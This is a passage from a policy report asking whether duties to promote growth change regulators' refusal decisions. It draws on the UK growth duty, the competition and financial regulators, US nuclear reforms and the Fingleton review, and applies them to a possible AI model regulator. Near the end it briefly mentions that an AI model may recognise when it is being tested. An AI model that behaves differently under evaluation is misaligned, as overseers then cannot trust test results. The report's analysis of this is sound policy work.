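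In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), Carrigan concluded that agencies with many programmes struggle largely because they are more likely to have to support and restrain the same target. An AI regulator with a growth aim would be in that position, because ministers want investment from the same companies whose models it might refuse. Congress acted on a similar worry when it split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, and again when it removed the aviation regulator's duty to promote aviation. Still, a duty to have regard to growth is much weaker support than leasing out oil fields, so its effect would probably be smaller.

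### Does safety produce growth through trust?

If safety wins public trust and trust brings customers, a regulator promotes growth by doing its ordinary job and hardly needs a separate economic aim. Roche, Clay and colleagues argue in *Fair Rules, Fair Growth*, a report from two British campaign groups, that strong rules attract investment by giving a country a reputation as a clean and stable place to do business. They cite a poll in which 79% of the public called rules and regulations important for a stable economy and a secure society. This approval does not show that people buy more of a product when the government regulates it.

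Peltzman's study contains a rough test of the trust argument. If stricter rules had made doctors trust new drugs more, demand at launch should have risen after 1962. Peltzman found that it fell, and attributed this to the law's limits on what companies could claim for their products. Thalidomide may also have frightened doctors, and trust may have had little room to grow because the US already had a drug safety law. Even so, a trust effect large enough to offset the cost of the new rules should have been at least partly visible in the data.

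Kingman and Vadera give a more encouraging example, Open Banking, which required Britain's largest banks to let customers share their account data securely with authorised rivals. It had about 17 million users by April 2026. Many of them would probably have hesitated to give an unknown start-up access to their bank account if no regulator had checked the company.

Safety and growth tend to go together when buyers cannot judge a product for themselves and an accident at one company would put them off the whole industry. A careful company then gains from official approval, but only if the regulator sometimes refuses it, because buyers learn nothing from a certificate that every company gets. These benefits build up over many decisions.

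The two aims can easily conflict in a single yes-or-no decision. Suppose approving a model would add £200 million to the British economy, while a disaster would cost £10 billion in lost adoption of AI and do another £20 billion of harm that growth figures would not include. A regulator that counted only growth should refuse if the chance of disaster was above 2%, since 2% of £10 billion is £200 million. If it counted the full £30 billion, it should refuse at anything above about 0.7%. Between those two figures, a regulator with the growth aim should approve a model that one with the wider aim should refuse. Officials with ten days of test results could not say with any confidence whether a model's risk was above or below either threshold.

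Trust is a particularly poor guide when the people harmed are not the customers. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes has no commercial reason to stop because the same model might help a stranger make a pathogen, so sales could stay high until someone used it to make one. If the model was already on sale in other countries, a disaster there would damage British confidence in AI even if the British regulator had refused it. Refusing the model would then have lost Britain the £200 million and protected little of the trust.

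## Have growth duties changed what regulators decide?

Britain has had its growth duty since 2017, long enough to compare economists' predictions about how officials respond to an economic aim with what regulators have done. Most of the official evidence is about activity, such as training courses and board discussions, but a regulator can discuss growth every month and still refuse the same products. Different decisions may not produce growth either, for example if a regulator approves more products but nobody buys them. A higher threshold for refusing products would show up in regulators' decisions, but the government has collected very little information about those.

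### What regulators say they changed

In July and August 2025 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, surveyed 61 bodies that the business department believed were under the growth duty. Of the 56 that replied, 40 (71%) said they had done something differently because of the duty.

| Change | Share of the 40 regulators |
|---|---|
| Discussed the duty at board meetings | 60% |
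| Changed governance arrangements | 38% |
| Changed decision-making criteria or internal reporting | 35% |
| Introduced training | 35% |
| Set up a new team | 15% |
| Changed regulatory decisions | 13% |
| Stopped an activity | 8% |

The 13% who had changed regulatory decisions amount to about five regulators, or 9% of all those who replied. The true number could be higher, since new criteria can alter later decisions without anyone attributing the change to the duty. It could be lower, because regulators know that ministers want to hear about change, and the auditors did not check the answers. The published results do not show whether these regulators approved things they would once have refused.

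In the auditors' most striking example, Ofgem, the energy regulator, said the duty had contributed to its decision to speed up £28 billion of investment in electricity transmission. Britain also needed those lines to connect new industrial customers and cleaner power stations, so Ofgem might well have made the same decision without the duty.

The National Audit Office could not conclude whether any of this had a material effect on growth, because the business department and the Treasury did not have the data. They had also never formally evaluated why some of the ten or more cost-cutting initiatives since 2005 worked better than others. The business department was not sure which bodies the duty covered. Of the 62 on its list, one no longer existed and ten told the auditors that the duty did not apply to them. Regulators that think they are outside the duty are unlikely to have changed their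 decisions because of it. McDougall (2026), then the responsible minister, made the fair legal point to a House of Lords committee that no list could be definitive, because regulatory functions can move from one body to another.

The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee took evidence on the auditors' findings and concluded in a June 2026 report that the Treasury did not know what risks it expected regulators to take, or how taking them would raise GDP. The government had completed only three of the 16 strategic policy statements meant to guide the main regulators. Officials defined growth as a rise in GDP but could not say over what period. The MPs pointed out that short-term growth might require lower prices in some industries, while long-term growth might require higher prices to pay for investment.

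The definition is so loose that officials can comply without changing much. A technology trade association told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that regulators could describe decisions they would have made anyway as good for growth. The head of the medicines regulator was comfortable with a stronger duty but did not expect it to "massively change" the agency's work, which already included getting medicines to patients quickly. The committee also referred to the "limited impact" of the existing duty.

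In its August reply, HM Treasury agreed to help departments write steers that clarify how much risk regulators should take, and to set a time horizon and further indicators for growth by spring 2027. If it does, later studies will be able to test regulators' decisions against clearer instructions.

### What the official form records

In 2016, Parliament passed a requirement for regulators to report on how the growth duty affects their work, but the UK government has not brought it into force. Instead, the government asks regulators to provide metrics through a form, *The Growth Duty Performance Framework* (2024). A minister confirmed in a written answer to Parliament that this process was voluntary (Madders, 2025, *Business*). Only 18 of about 60 regulators had completed the form by November 2025, and they supplied few numbers.

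Regulators use the form to report how many applications they received, approved and rejected, and how many were incomplete or withdrawn. The form has no line for the reasons, so a regulator that halved its rejections would report the same figures whether applicants had improved their products or officials had accepted weaker evidence. It also has no line for enforcement notices, prosecutions, approvals that the regulator later reversed, or harm from products it approved.

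Other parts of the form favour deregulation. Regulators count the rules they have streamlined, relaxed or revoked, but not those they have tightened. They can score themselves from 0 to 5 for being "pro-innovation". They are also supposed to report what proportion of their interventions measurably affected indicators such as GDP, which hardly any regulator could work out. Even if every regulator completed the form each year, nobody could use it to tell whether refusal thresholds had moved.

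### The competition regulator

The clearest change in decisions came at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which the statutory growth duty does not cover. The CMA can block a merger that would substantially reduce competition. Its staff look at hundreds of deals a year informally and open a phase 1 investigation into a few dozen. If they find a problem, the companies can offer a remedy, such as selling part of the business. Without a remedy, the CMA may refer the deal to a much longer phase 2 inquiry, after which it can prohibit the merger.

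Ministers tried to change the CMA's approach by changing its leadership. On 13 January 2025 the CMA told the government in a letter that it was "fully supportive" of the drive for growth, according to the law firm Willkie. Eight days later ministers removed its chair, Marcus Bokkerink. They were not convinced that the CMA was focused enough on growth, the BBC reported in *Government ousts UK competition watchdog chair*, and government sources said they wanted to send a signal to investors. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, said he had made way for someone who did "share the mission" (Alliance News, *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor*, 2025). Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, replaced him as interim chair and later took the job permanently.

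The strategic steer putting growth first followed that spring. The CMA promised to improve its pace, predictability, proportionality and process, as Macfarlanes describes in *Confirmation of CMA permanent chair highlights the political tightrope*.

The merger figures changed a great deal. Those in the table come from *UK merger control* (O'Carroll, 2026), which O'Carroll presented while serving as the CMA's senior director for mergers. Each year runs from April to March, which puts ministers' replacement of the CMA's chair late in the middle year.

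| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 decisions | 54 | 41 | 32 |
| Case review meetings | 32 | 20 | 7 |
| Cleared at phase 1 with remedies | 26 | 5 | 4 |
| Referred to phase 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Prohibited after phase 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The CMA holds a case review meeting when its phase 1 investigators have significant concerns about a deal. In the 20 years before 2025/26 it had never held fewer than 18 in a year. The meetings also fell from about one for every two phase 1 decisions to about one for every five.

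The CMA's merger prohibitions did not fall. There were two in 2025/26 and none the year before. One of the two was a second decision on a deal the CMA had already blocked, made after a tribunal sent the case back (Macfarlanes, *The year in UK mergers*), so only one prohibition was new. We can infer almost nothing about a trend from numbers this small.

Much of the decline also came too early for the new chair to have caused it. The CMA's *Annual merger investigation outcomes* (2026) records, by calendar year, 56 phase 1 investigations in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. Phase 2 investigations fell from ten to five and then to four. *Merger outcomes before and after the 'CMA reset'* (Dubowitz and Pritchard, 2026) covers 344 of the most serious merger outcomes since 2003. It finds that the CMA intervened unusually often between 2018 and 2023, so some of the later fall may be a return to its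 earlier rate of intervention. Dubowitz and Pritchard date the sharp decline to 2024–25 and say their conclusions hold for 2025 alone. One works for an economic consultancy and the other for a law firm, and such firms advise merging companies.

The CMA says the figures depend on how many large deals arise and whether they threaten competition (PYMNTS). The number of deals cannot fully explain them. CMA staff reviewed 901 transactions in 2023/24 and called in 22 for investigation, while in 2025/26 they reviewed 902 and called in 14. The consultancy Compass Lexecon (2026) likewise found that merger activity did not explain why the CMA made only eight significant interventions in 2025, the fewest in 20 years.

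A change in the mix of deals is harder to rule out, because 900 mergers would lead to fewer investigations if more of them were harmless. Companies that expected a more lenient CMA might also have attempted riskier mergers, in which case the figures would understate the change in the CMA's decisions. The law also changed in January 2025, removing some deals between small companies from the CMA's jurisdiction and adding certain deals by very large companies under a new test.

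The growth agenda's influence is easier to see in the speed of decisions. The CMA set itself a target of 25 working days for straightforward clearances, and the average for cases under the target fell from 36 days to 24. Phase 2 inquiries, which involve the difficult decisions, took 6.3 months, slightly longer than the year before. This fits the prediction that officials will work hardest on what ministers can measure, though it doesn't show that they examined the easy cases less carefully.

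The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that the CMA now clears more deals on the basis of a short briefing paper, without a formal investigation. It is also more willing to accept promises about how a company will behave, where it once preferred the company to sell assets. Both changes affect decisions made before a prohibition is in question. An AI regulator under similar pressure might investigate fewer models, or accept a developer's promise to monitor misuse where it would once have insisted on more testing. A count of refusals would miss these changes if the regulator still refused as many models as before.

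### The financial regulators

The Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms treat their customers, have had their secondary growth objectives since August 2023. Both report on them more than most regulators report on the general growth duty. The FCA is in its third year of publishing *Secondary international competitiveness and growth objective (SICGO) metrics*, which it agreed to do after the Treasury asked for ideas on how to measure success.

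Some of the most concrete results concern paperwork. In September 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority proposed to scrap 37 reporting templates that it did not need for supervision, and estimated that this would save banks £26 million a year. That is less than half a percent of the government's £5.6 billion savings target for all businesses. Brexit also helps explain the proposal, since the regulator had inherited many of its reporting requirements from the EU and was only then gaining the power to change them.

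Regulators have also cited competitiveness when making more important decisions. In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority postponed Basel 3.1, a set of new international capital rules for banks, by a year to January 2027. It cited competitiveness and growth, as well as uncertainty about when the US would apply the same rules. Two months later the FCA dropped a plan to name more of the firms it was investigating, after strong opposition from the industry, ministers and peers. The competitiveness objective gave opponents a good argument, but the plan was so unpopular that it might have failed anyway.

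The House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee examined the objective in its 2025 report *Growing pains*. It found that a culture of risk aversion and inefficient processes were still holding the sector back, and called for an independent study comparing compliance costs in Britain with those in other countries. Much of its evidence came from the firms that bear those costs, but they would have had little reason to complain so much about the regulators' caution if they had seen it fall sharply. In August 2026 HM Treasury nevertheless referred to the "success" of the objective, without giving a figure for its effect on growth.

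A better-documented increase in approvals began ten years before the objective existed. In 2013 the two regulators began giving would-be banks free advice and a dedicated case officer before they applied. The National Audit Office counts 45 new retail banks between 2013 and 2023, against 17 in the previous 11 years. Other things changed after the financial crisis, so the advice cannot explain the whole increase. Still, offering such advice is a way for a regulator to approve more applicants without lowering its standards, and it can do so without a growth objective.

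### How researchers could find out

Researchers could learn more by comparing regulators that came under the growth duty with similar ones that did not. The best comparison may be in workplace safety. The Health and Safety Executive, which inspects factories and building sites, came under the duty in 2017. Local councils enforce the same law in shops, offices and warehouses but did not come under the duty. Both can order dangerous work to stop.

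Suppose the Executive's inspectors issued such orders after 10 in every 100 inspections before 2017 and 7 afterwards, while the councils' rate fell from 10 to 9. The councils' figures suggest that the Executive's rate would have fallen by one point anyway, so the duty might explain the other two. This holds only if the two rates would otherwise have moved together, so researchers should first check whether they did before 2017. The check should start well before 2017, because the government announced its plans for a duty in 2012 and some regulators may have adjusted early.

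The extension of the duty to Ofcom, Ofgem and Ofwat in May 2024 allows a second test. These three regulators can serve as a comparison group before that date, and afterwards as a group whose behaviour might change. But the duty's effect can be isolated for only about seven months. In December 2024 the prime minister and two colleagues wrote to 17 regulators telling them to prioritise growth, including several without the duty, such as the CMA and the Pensions Regulator. From then on, the regulators available for comparison were under much the same pressure as those with the duty.

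For each regulator, researchers would need yearly counts of applications, refusals, withdrawals, enforcement notices and prosecutions, along with decision times. They would also need counts of reversed decisions, which help show whether the original decisions were right. If refusals fell and regulators later withdrew more approvals, officials had probably let through more dangerous products. If fewer refused applicants won their appeals, officials had probably become better at avoiding wrongful refusals. The government's *Regulation Performance Dashboard* (2025) brings together performance indicators for the main regulators, but it first appeared in October 2025, so researchers would have to assemble earlier figures from annual reports and case files.

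Budget changes could mislead researchers who are trying to measure the effect of a growth duty. A regulator that loses a fifth of its lawyers will prosecute less, whatever it thinks about growth. If it also sends its remaining inspectors only to the worst sites, the number of notices per inspection may rise while the total number of notices falls. Researchers can adjust for staff numbers and for the kinds of site inspected if the regulators kept good records.

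It is harder to allow for firms that stop applying. Suppose a regulator receives 100 licence applications, approves 80 good ones and refuses 20 weak ones. The next year it publishes clearer guidance, and 15 of the weak applicants do not apply. It now refuses 5 of 85, so its refusal rate has dropped from 20% to about 6% although its threshold has not changed. Conversely, if officials start to accept weaker evidence, more weak companies may apply, and the refusal rate can stay at 20% despite the lower standard.

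When refusals are very rare, a growth duty's effect on them is hard to detect, even with better records. Suppose a regulator refuses two products a year on average until a growth duty cuts this to one. It would refuse about ten products in the five years before the change and about five in the five years after. A drop of that size could easily happen by chance, and a standard statistical test would detect the difference only about one time in five. Researchers would need roughly 25 years of data on each side of the change to have a good chance of detecting it. A regulator of frontier models might make only a few dozen decisions in its first years and refuse one or none.

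Researchers could learn more by looking at what officials do before a refusal, such as how often they demand more tests, attach conditions or delay a release. They could also run an experiment in which several hundred officials from different regulators read the same file about a doubtful product and say whether they would approve it. Half of them, chosen at random, would first read a ministerial steer on growth. Varying the evidence in the file would show at what point each group started to refuse. This would measure the threshold for refusal directly and would not depend on who applied. But because the product is imaginary, officials would not have to face a minister or worry about an accident, so they might decide differently in a real case.

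## What happened when nuclear safety regulators were told to help the industry grow?

The United States has regulated nuclear power both with and without a duty to promote it. From 1954, a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, encouraged companies to build reactors and decided whether those reactors were safe enough to run. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to a separate energy agency. Fifty years later, Congress and then the president told the NRC to pay more attention to the benefits of nuclear power. British ministers now want to give their nuclear regulator similar instructions.

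### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

By the early 1970s critics were accusing the Atomic Energy Commission of being too lenient with the industry it was trying to create. The most damaging dispute concerned the emergency system that floods a reactor core with water if its normal cooling fails. In small-scale tests in Idaho, the emergency water failed to reach the simulated core. Nobody knew whether a full-size reactor would behave the same way, so the tests left a gap in the evidence that reactors were safe without showing that they were dangerous. The commission adopted interim rules and went on issuing licences. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts testified that they doubted the rules were good enough.

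The hearings suggest that the commission's managers had given little weight to doubts that already existed inside the agency, which is a slightly different problem from demanding too much evidence of danger. The leaders of such an agency may sincerely believe that the evidence of danger is weak.

Separating the two jobs did not fully solve this. The NRC took over the old commission's regulatory staff. Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC's work.

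### From "adequate protection" to "enabling"

The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024 with support from both parties, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement within a year. According to the Act's text, as quoted in the NRC's voting record, the new statement had to provide for regulation that is efficient and "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The Act does not define "unnecessarily", its most important word, just as the British growth duty does not define "needed" in its preference for action "only when it is needed". Refusing a reactor would not be an unnecessary limit if the NRC had to do it to keep people safe.

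The NRC's old mission was to license and regulate nuclear materials to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety", and it also included aims for defence and the environment (reproduced by World Nuclear News in *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*). On 24 January 2025, the NRC (2025) announced a new mission that omits the phrase about adequate protection. Under the new wording, the agency protects the public and advances national security "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

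Congress had not asked the NRC to remove its old mission statement. Agency lawyers Ezell, Gamin and colleagues drafted four options, one of which kept the old statement and added a sentence. The agency's senior staff recommended something similar to that option, according to Exchange Monitor (2024). The commissioners chose a bolder text than either that option or the staff's recommendation.

The new mission statement has little legal effect, because it cannot amend the Atomic Energy Act, which still sets adequate protection as the standard. In a vote published by the NRC, one commissioner cited the lawyers' view that the ADVANCE Act did not change the agency's core role. The mission statement could have a larger effect on staff. In November 2025 the NRC told Congress that it had written guidance on aligning its work with the new mission.

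### Deadlines, radiation and a dismissal

President Trump went further in an executive order of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). He accused the NRC of making a "fundamental error" by trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without proper regard for the downsides of such caution. The order requires the NRC to consider not only safety but also the benefits of nuclear power to economic and national security, which amounts to a have-regard duty. This duty is harder to enforce than the British growth duty because the order gives nobody a right to sue and applies only as far as existing law allows.

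The order's main evidence is that companies completed 133 of the reactors the government authorised between 1954 and 1978, while only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. An over-cautious regulator and a lack of customers probably both contributed to this drop, but the order mentions only the regulator. American utilities cancelled dozens of reactors from the mid-1970s as demand for electricity slowed and building costs rose.

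The order requires the NRC to decide within 18 months on an application to build and run a new reactor, and within a year on one to keep an existing reactor running. Only a failure by the applicant can pause these deadlines. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order caps those fees, so the agency would bear the cost of a review that overran.

The NRC can meet a deadline for a decision by refusing the application. In January 2022, it refused an application from Oklo, a start-up that wanted to build a small reactor, about 22 months after the company applied, because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents. An applicant for a reactor licence has the burden of proof, so officials who run out of time with gaps in the evidence can say no, and a strict deadline might even produce more refusals. However, the order also says that a "reasonably diligent applicant"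 must be able to get through the process successfully in the time allowed, so officials who refused a diligent company in month 18 would have to justify their decision.

The order also tells the NRC to reconsider how it assesses radiation risk. Regulators in most countries use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation carries some risk of cancer, rising in proportion to the dose. This model is the basis for the rule that operators should keep doses as low as they reasonably can. Trump's order says the model lacks a sound scientific basis and leads to absurd results, such as protecting people from doses lower than those they receive from nature.

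At very low doses of radiation, the risk, if there is one, is too small for studies of cancer patients to detect reliably. Regulators who use the linear model assume that these doses cause some harm, while those who use a threshold model assume that doses below the threshold are safe. Switching models would therefore shift part of the burden of proof, even if the legal standard of protection stayed the same.

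Three weeks after the order, on 13 June 2025, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC until January. The law allows a president to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Hanson said Trump had given no such cause. In *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083*, Hanson (2025) had approved the proposals for the new mission statement in part and disapproved them in part. Commissioners considering an unpopular refusal now know that they could lose their jobs over it. That may influence them more than the mission statement does, much as the removal of the chair of Britain's competition regulator sent a message that was not in any statute.

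The NRC has since approved several projects. In July 2025 it allowed the Palisades plant in Michigan, which had closed in 2022, to return to operating status. In December it finished its safety review of TerraPower's planned sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, taking about 18 months instead of the scheduled 27, and it issued the construction permit in March 2026. The TerraPower review shows that the NRC can work faster, but not that it accepted weaker evidence, since it might have approved the same reactor on the original schedule. Its decision on another application with gaps like Oklo's would be a better test of whether it now accepts weaker evidence.

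These approvals also show little about the new rules. TerraPower applied in early 2024, before the ADVANCE Act. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), the NRC had until 23 February 2026 to propose a complete revision of its regulations and until 23 November to finish it. Congress is also considering further changes. *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (Finan, 2026) describes six bills that a House committee approved unanimously in September, on issues including hearings, staffing and independent technical review. Finan lists the NRC's capacity among the unsolved problems. The 2025 order required the NRC to cut staff but allowed the teams that license new reactors to grow.

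### How safe is safe enough in Britain?

British law sets a few fixed limits on radiation doses. Even within those limits, a nuclear operator must keep reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes largely from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner had died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed, and the Coal Board argued that it could not afford to prop up every roadway. The Court of Appeal held that the risk must be weighed against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it. An employer may omit a precaution only if this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and the employer must prove that it is.

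The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, uses two benchmarks for each main type of risk. A new plant should at least meet the "basic safety level". The "basic safety objective" is much stricter, and once a plant meets it, inspectors normally stop asking for more. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a government taskforce's report (Fingleton, 2025), explains how people apply the "gross disproportion" test between the two benchmarks. At the basic safety level, an operator can omit a precaution only if it costs ten times what it is worth. At the objective, the factor falls to one.

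Suppose an extra pump would cut the chance of a serious accident from 3 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 100,000. If the accident would do £1.25 billion of harm, the pump is worth £25,000 a year, or £1 million over 40 years. It costs £5 million, so a company that simply compared costs and benefits would not buy it. If the plant only just meets the basic safety level, the operator must buy the pump anyway, because it costs five times its benefit and the law, on this reading, requires safety measures that cost up to ten times theirs. An operator whose plant already meets the objective can leave the pump out.

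The factor also affects how much evidence an inspector needs. With a factor of ten, the operator must install the £5 million pump if it would prevent at least £500,000 of harm, but with a factor of one, that threshold would rise to £5 million. An inspector who wanted the pump would then need to point to ten times as much danger, even though the operator would still have the burden of proof.

According to the UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), this calculation includes only the risk and the sacrifice belonging to the operator's own business. It leaves out the value of the reactor's electricity. The ONR can, however, consider some wider matters when it decides what action to take.

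It is also uncertain whether gross disproportion is still the law. In 2011 Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, called it "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, and lawyers disagree about whether this remark binds other courts. The answer matters outside nuclear power because the same statute covers other workplaces (Nail, 2025, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*).

### The Fingleton review

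Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce in February 2025, led by John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading. In the final report that November, Fingleton found that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and blamed a system that "punishes failure but cannot reward success". Peltzman and others made the same argument about American drug regulation, but Fingleton also blamed indecisive ministers and companies with little reason to control costs.

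The most persuasive example is the ONR's radiation target for people living near a nuclear site, which is 0.02 millisieverts a year. The ONR derived it from a one-in-a-million annual risk of death, which British regulators regard as broadly acceptable. Under the linear model, the added risk of fatal cancer is 5% per sievert, so a one-in-a-million risk corresponds to 0.02 millisieverts. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical treatment, and a transatlantic flight adds 0.08. The ONR tightened its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, not because scientists had found radiation to be more harmful.

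Inspectors are supposed to use these targets to decide when to stop, but companies treat them as requirements. When Hitachi-GE sought approval for a reactor already proven abroad, it added expensive filters that reduced emissions by an amount equal to a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Some ONR inspectors also objected to the position of its fuel pool, and one of the alternatives discussed needed a ramp 230 metres long. The ONR accepted the original position after much delay and expense. Companies can save money and time by arguing, as the Atomic Weapons Establishment did when it pressed for more proportionate earthquake protection at a new building and saved about £94 million and nine months.

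The ONR did not refuse the reactor in either Hitachi-GE example. The over-caution that Fingleton describes mostly took the form of extra conditions and long arguments, so a count of refusals would have missed it. *Ways of Working* notes that nuclear regulators already had to comply with the growth duty. If Fingleton is right about how cautious they remained, the duty had done little to reduce their caution.

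Readers can't check all of this, because Fingleton withheld the evidence behind the case studies so that people could speak openly. Britain's high costs also have other causes. Construction of Hinkley Point C began 22 years after the previous British reactor started up, and by then much of the skilled workforce had retired or moved on. Some of the most expensive examples have nothing to do with radiation. *Britain Rethinks Its Nature Protections to Unlock Nuclear Development* (Carbonez, 2026) reports that three measures to protect fish at Hinkley will cost more than $926 million. One of them, a network of underwater speakers, should save fewer than one salmon a year, along with 18 Allis shad and hundreds of other fish.

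Fingleton made 47 recommendations. The government's full reply came in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March.

| Subject | Fingleton's proposal | Government's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable risk | Ministers define it, and very low risks normally count as ALARP | Expert panel to define the terms and consider the presumption |
| Gross disproportion | Replace it with a broader test of what is proportionate | Define it in legislation |
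| Radiation | Review the targets | Review the targets, but keep the linear model and legal dose limits |
| Disputed decisions | A new Commission for Nuclear Regulation | Agreed, to be fully working by summer 2028 |
| Growth | A strategic steer from the prime minister | Steer issued, and a new role for the ONR in law |

The proposal on very low risks would partly reverse the burden of proof. At present, an operator must adopt any reasonably practicable precaution, even at a plant that meets the objective. Under Fingleton's proposal, the ONR would need "strong and compelling reasons" to ask for more at such a plant. The broader test of proportion would also take into account whether a precaution might prevent a desirable activity, so the calculation would include the reactor's benefits, which it now excludes.

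The commission Fingleton proposed would have speed, cost and innovation as secondary duties. Its primary duty would be both to protect people and to "enable" the safe deployment of nuclear technology, so even that duty combines protection with promotion. Fingleton nevertheless insisted that nobody outside the ONR should intervene in its safety decisions. The taskforce also considered moving the ONR under the energy department but made no recommendation, partly because some people feared for its independence under a department that promotes nuclear power, a concern the US Congress also had in 1974.

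The government describes the ONR's new role in two ways. In the summary of its reply, it promises a "statutory objective" to further the country's growth, climate and security goals, but in the detailed plan it promises only the "ability to consider" such matters. That ability would permit the ONR to consider growth without requiring it to, which is weaker than the duty it already has. Whether a company could complain in court that the ONR had neglected growth will depend on which version becomes law.

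Neither version has become law. Ministers announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill in May 2026, but the King's Speech gave little detail about it (39 Essex Chambers, *The Nuclear Regulation Bill*, 2026). By the end of September, the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, and the promised definitions of risk were more than 90 days late (Wangmo, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, 2026). In late November, the government still aimed to finish by the end of 2027 (Bradstock, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, 2026).

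### How regulators and critics replied

The ONR accepted much of the criticism. In its *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report* (2025), it acknowledged that companies rarely challenge its decisions and that an independent review of its culture had found a tendency towards "perfectionism and risk aversion". It welcomed a steer from ministers but insisted its assessments must stay independent. It hoped to assess reactor designs within two years and decide on site licences within one, if companies submitted good applications for mature technology.

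Since then the ONR has made the changes it can without legislation. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) describes a new group meant to improve coordination between regulators and resolve problems earlier in major projects, and new guidance meant to produce clearer safety cases. The ONR also consulted on revised principles for its inspectors, which it expected to publish in December 2026. The Environment Agency supports the reforms too, but warned that it needs enough nuclear experts to carry them out alongside its existing work. A shortage of experts could slow decisions or make them less careful.

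The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament rejects the whole approach. Its general secretary, Sophie Bolt, argues in Salisbury CND's *Sophie Bolt (CND)* (2026) that the rules exist because nuclear power is inherently dangerous, as Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima showed, and that cutting them will make the industry more dangerous. This is a good reason to be careful about which rules to cut, but a less convincing defence of Hitachi-GE's filters, which would not have prevented any of those accidents. Extra precautions can also add danger. Fingleton reports that some alternatives to Hitachi-GE's fuel pool would have increased risk, and the British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* describes research in which operators of heavily engineered systems came to focus on paperwork instead of the plant.

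Other regulators may soon receive steers under the Regulating for Growth Bill. Carr doubts that the steers will achieve much, citing Fingleton's review as evidence that well-meant initiatives gradually create risk aversion, which a single document will rarely undo.

### From reactors to AI models

A reactor cannot start without a licence. The Rolls-Royce small reactor cleared one legal hurdle in July 2026, but peers heard in the debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026) that it still needed environmental permits, a site licence and planning consent. If nuclear officials hesitate, the project is delayed but the public stays safe. An AI developer can generally release a model unless somebody stops it, so if officials hesitate, the release goes ahead and the public may be exposed to harm. Most complaints about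 nuclear regulators concern the harm done by delaying projects, which is different from the harm an AI oversight body would do by being slow to hold back a model.

Nuclear engineers can also estimate risk in a way that AI developers cannot. They break an accident down into steps and give each one a probability based on operating records and tests. For example, if a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the main pump then fails one time in 100, and the backup pump fails one time in 10, the chance of all three happening is one in a million per year. The estimate can be wrong if its assumptions are wrong. At Fukushima, a single tsunami disabled power supplies that were meant to back each other up. But inspectors can dispute each figure separately, and the estimates can be checked against thousands of reactor-years of operation.

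Nobody has comparable failure rates for an AI model that may recognise when it is being tested, and developers replace models long before they could collect decades of records. Experts might put the yearly chance that a model enables a catastrophe anywhere between one in 1,000 and one in a million. That thousandfold range would matter far more than whether the law multiplies a precaution's benefit by ten or by one. The choice of estimate would therefore decide whether a precaution was justified, and a growth mandate could influence that choice without any change to the legal test.

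Part of Fingleton's case for relaxing nuclear standards is that decades of tightening have brought some targets to levels at which they protect almost nobody, so the ONR can loosen them at little risk. AI regulators have not had time to build up such excess. They could do so if they required every company to match each improvement in the safest company's safeguards, as happened with the dose targets.

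One of Fingleton's ideas would transfer more easily to AI. A single Hinkley reactor could avoid about 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year. Fingleton wants ministers to weigh that benefit once, when they define how much risk the country will tolerate, and inspectors to apply the definition without weighing the benefit again at each inspection. Ministers could do the same for frontier models, for which Britain still has no agreed risk thresholds. If they wanted to accept more danger for the sake of growth, they would have to say so publicly, and officials testing a particular model would not have to guess how much risk was acceptable.

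In the cooling dispute of the 1970s, small-scale tests raised doubts about full-size reactors, and an agency that wanted those reactors built had to interpret the results. An AI body that both tries to attract developers and tests their models would be in much the same position, and published thresholds would not prevent a similar dispute. Its testers would need a way to make their doubts public before the decision, including doubts their managers thought were minor.

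## What is the UK AI Security Institute for, and could it refuse a model?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical specialists who test frontier models, but it has no power to refuse one. If Parliament created such a power, AISI would probably supply most of the evidence for using it. Ministers would then largely determine the grounds for refusing a model through the risks they ask AISI to look for.

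### From safety to security

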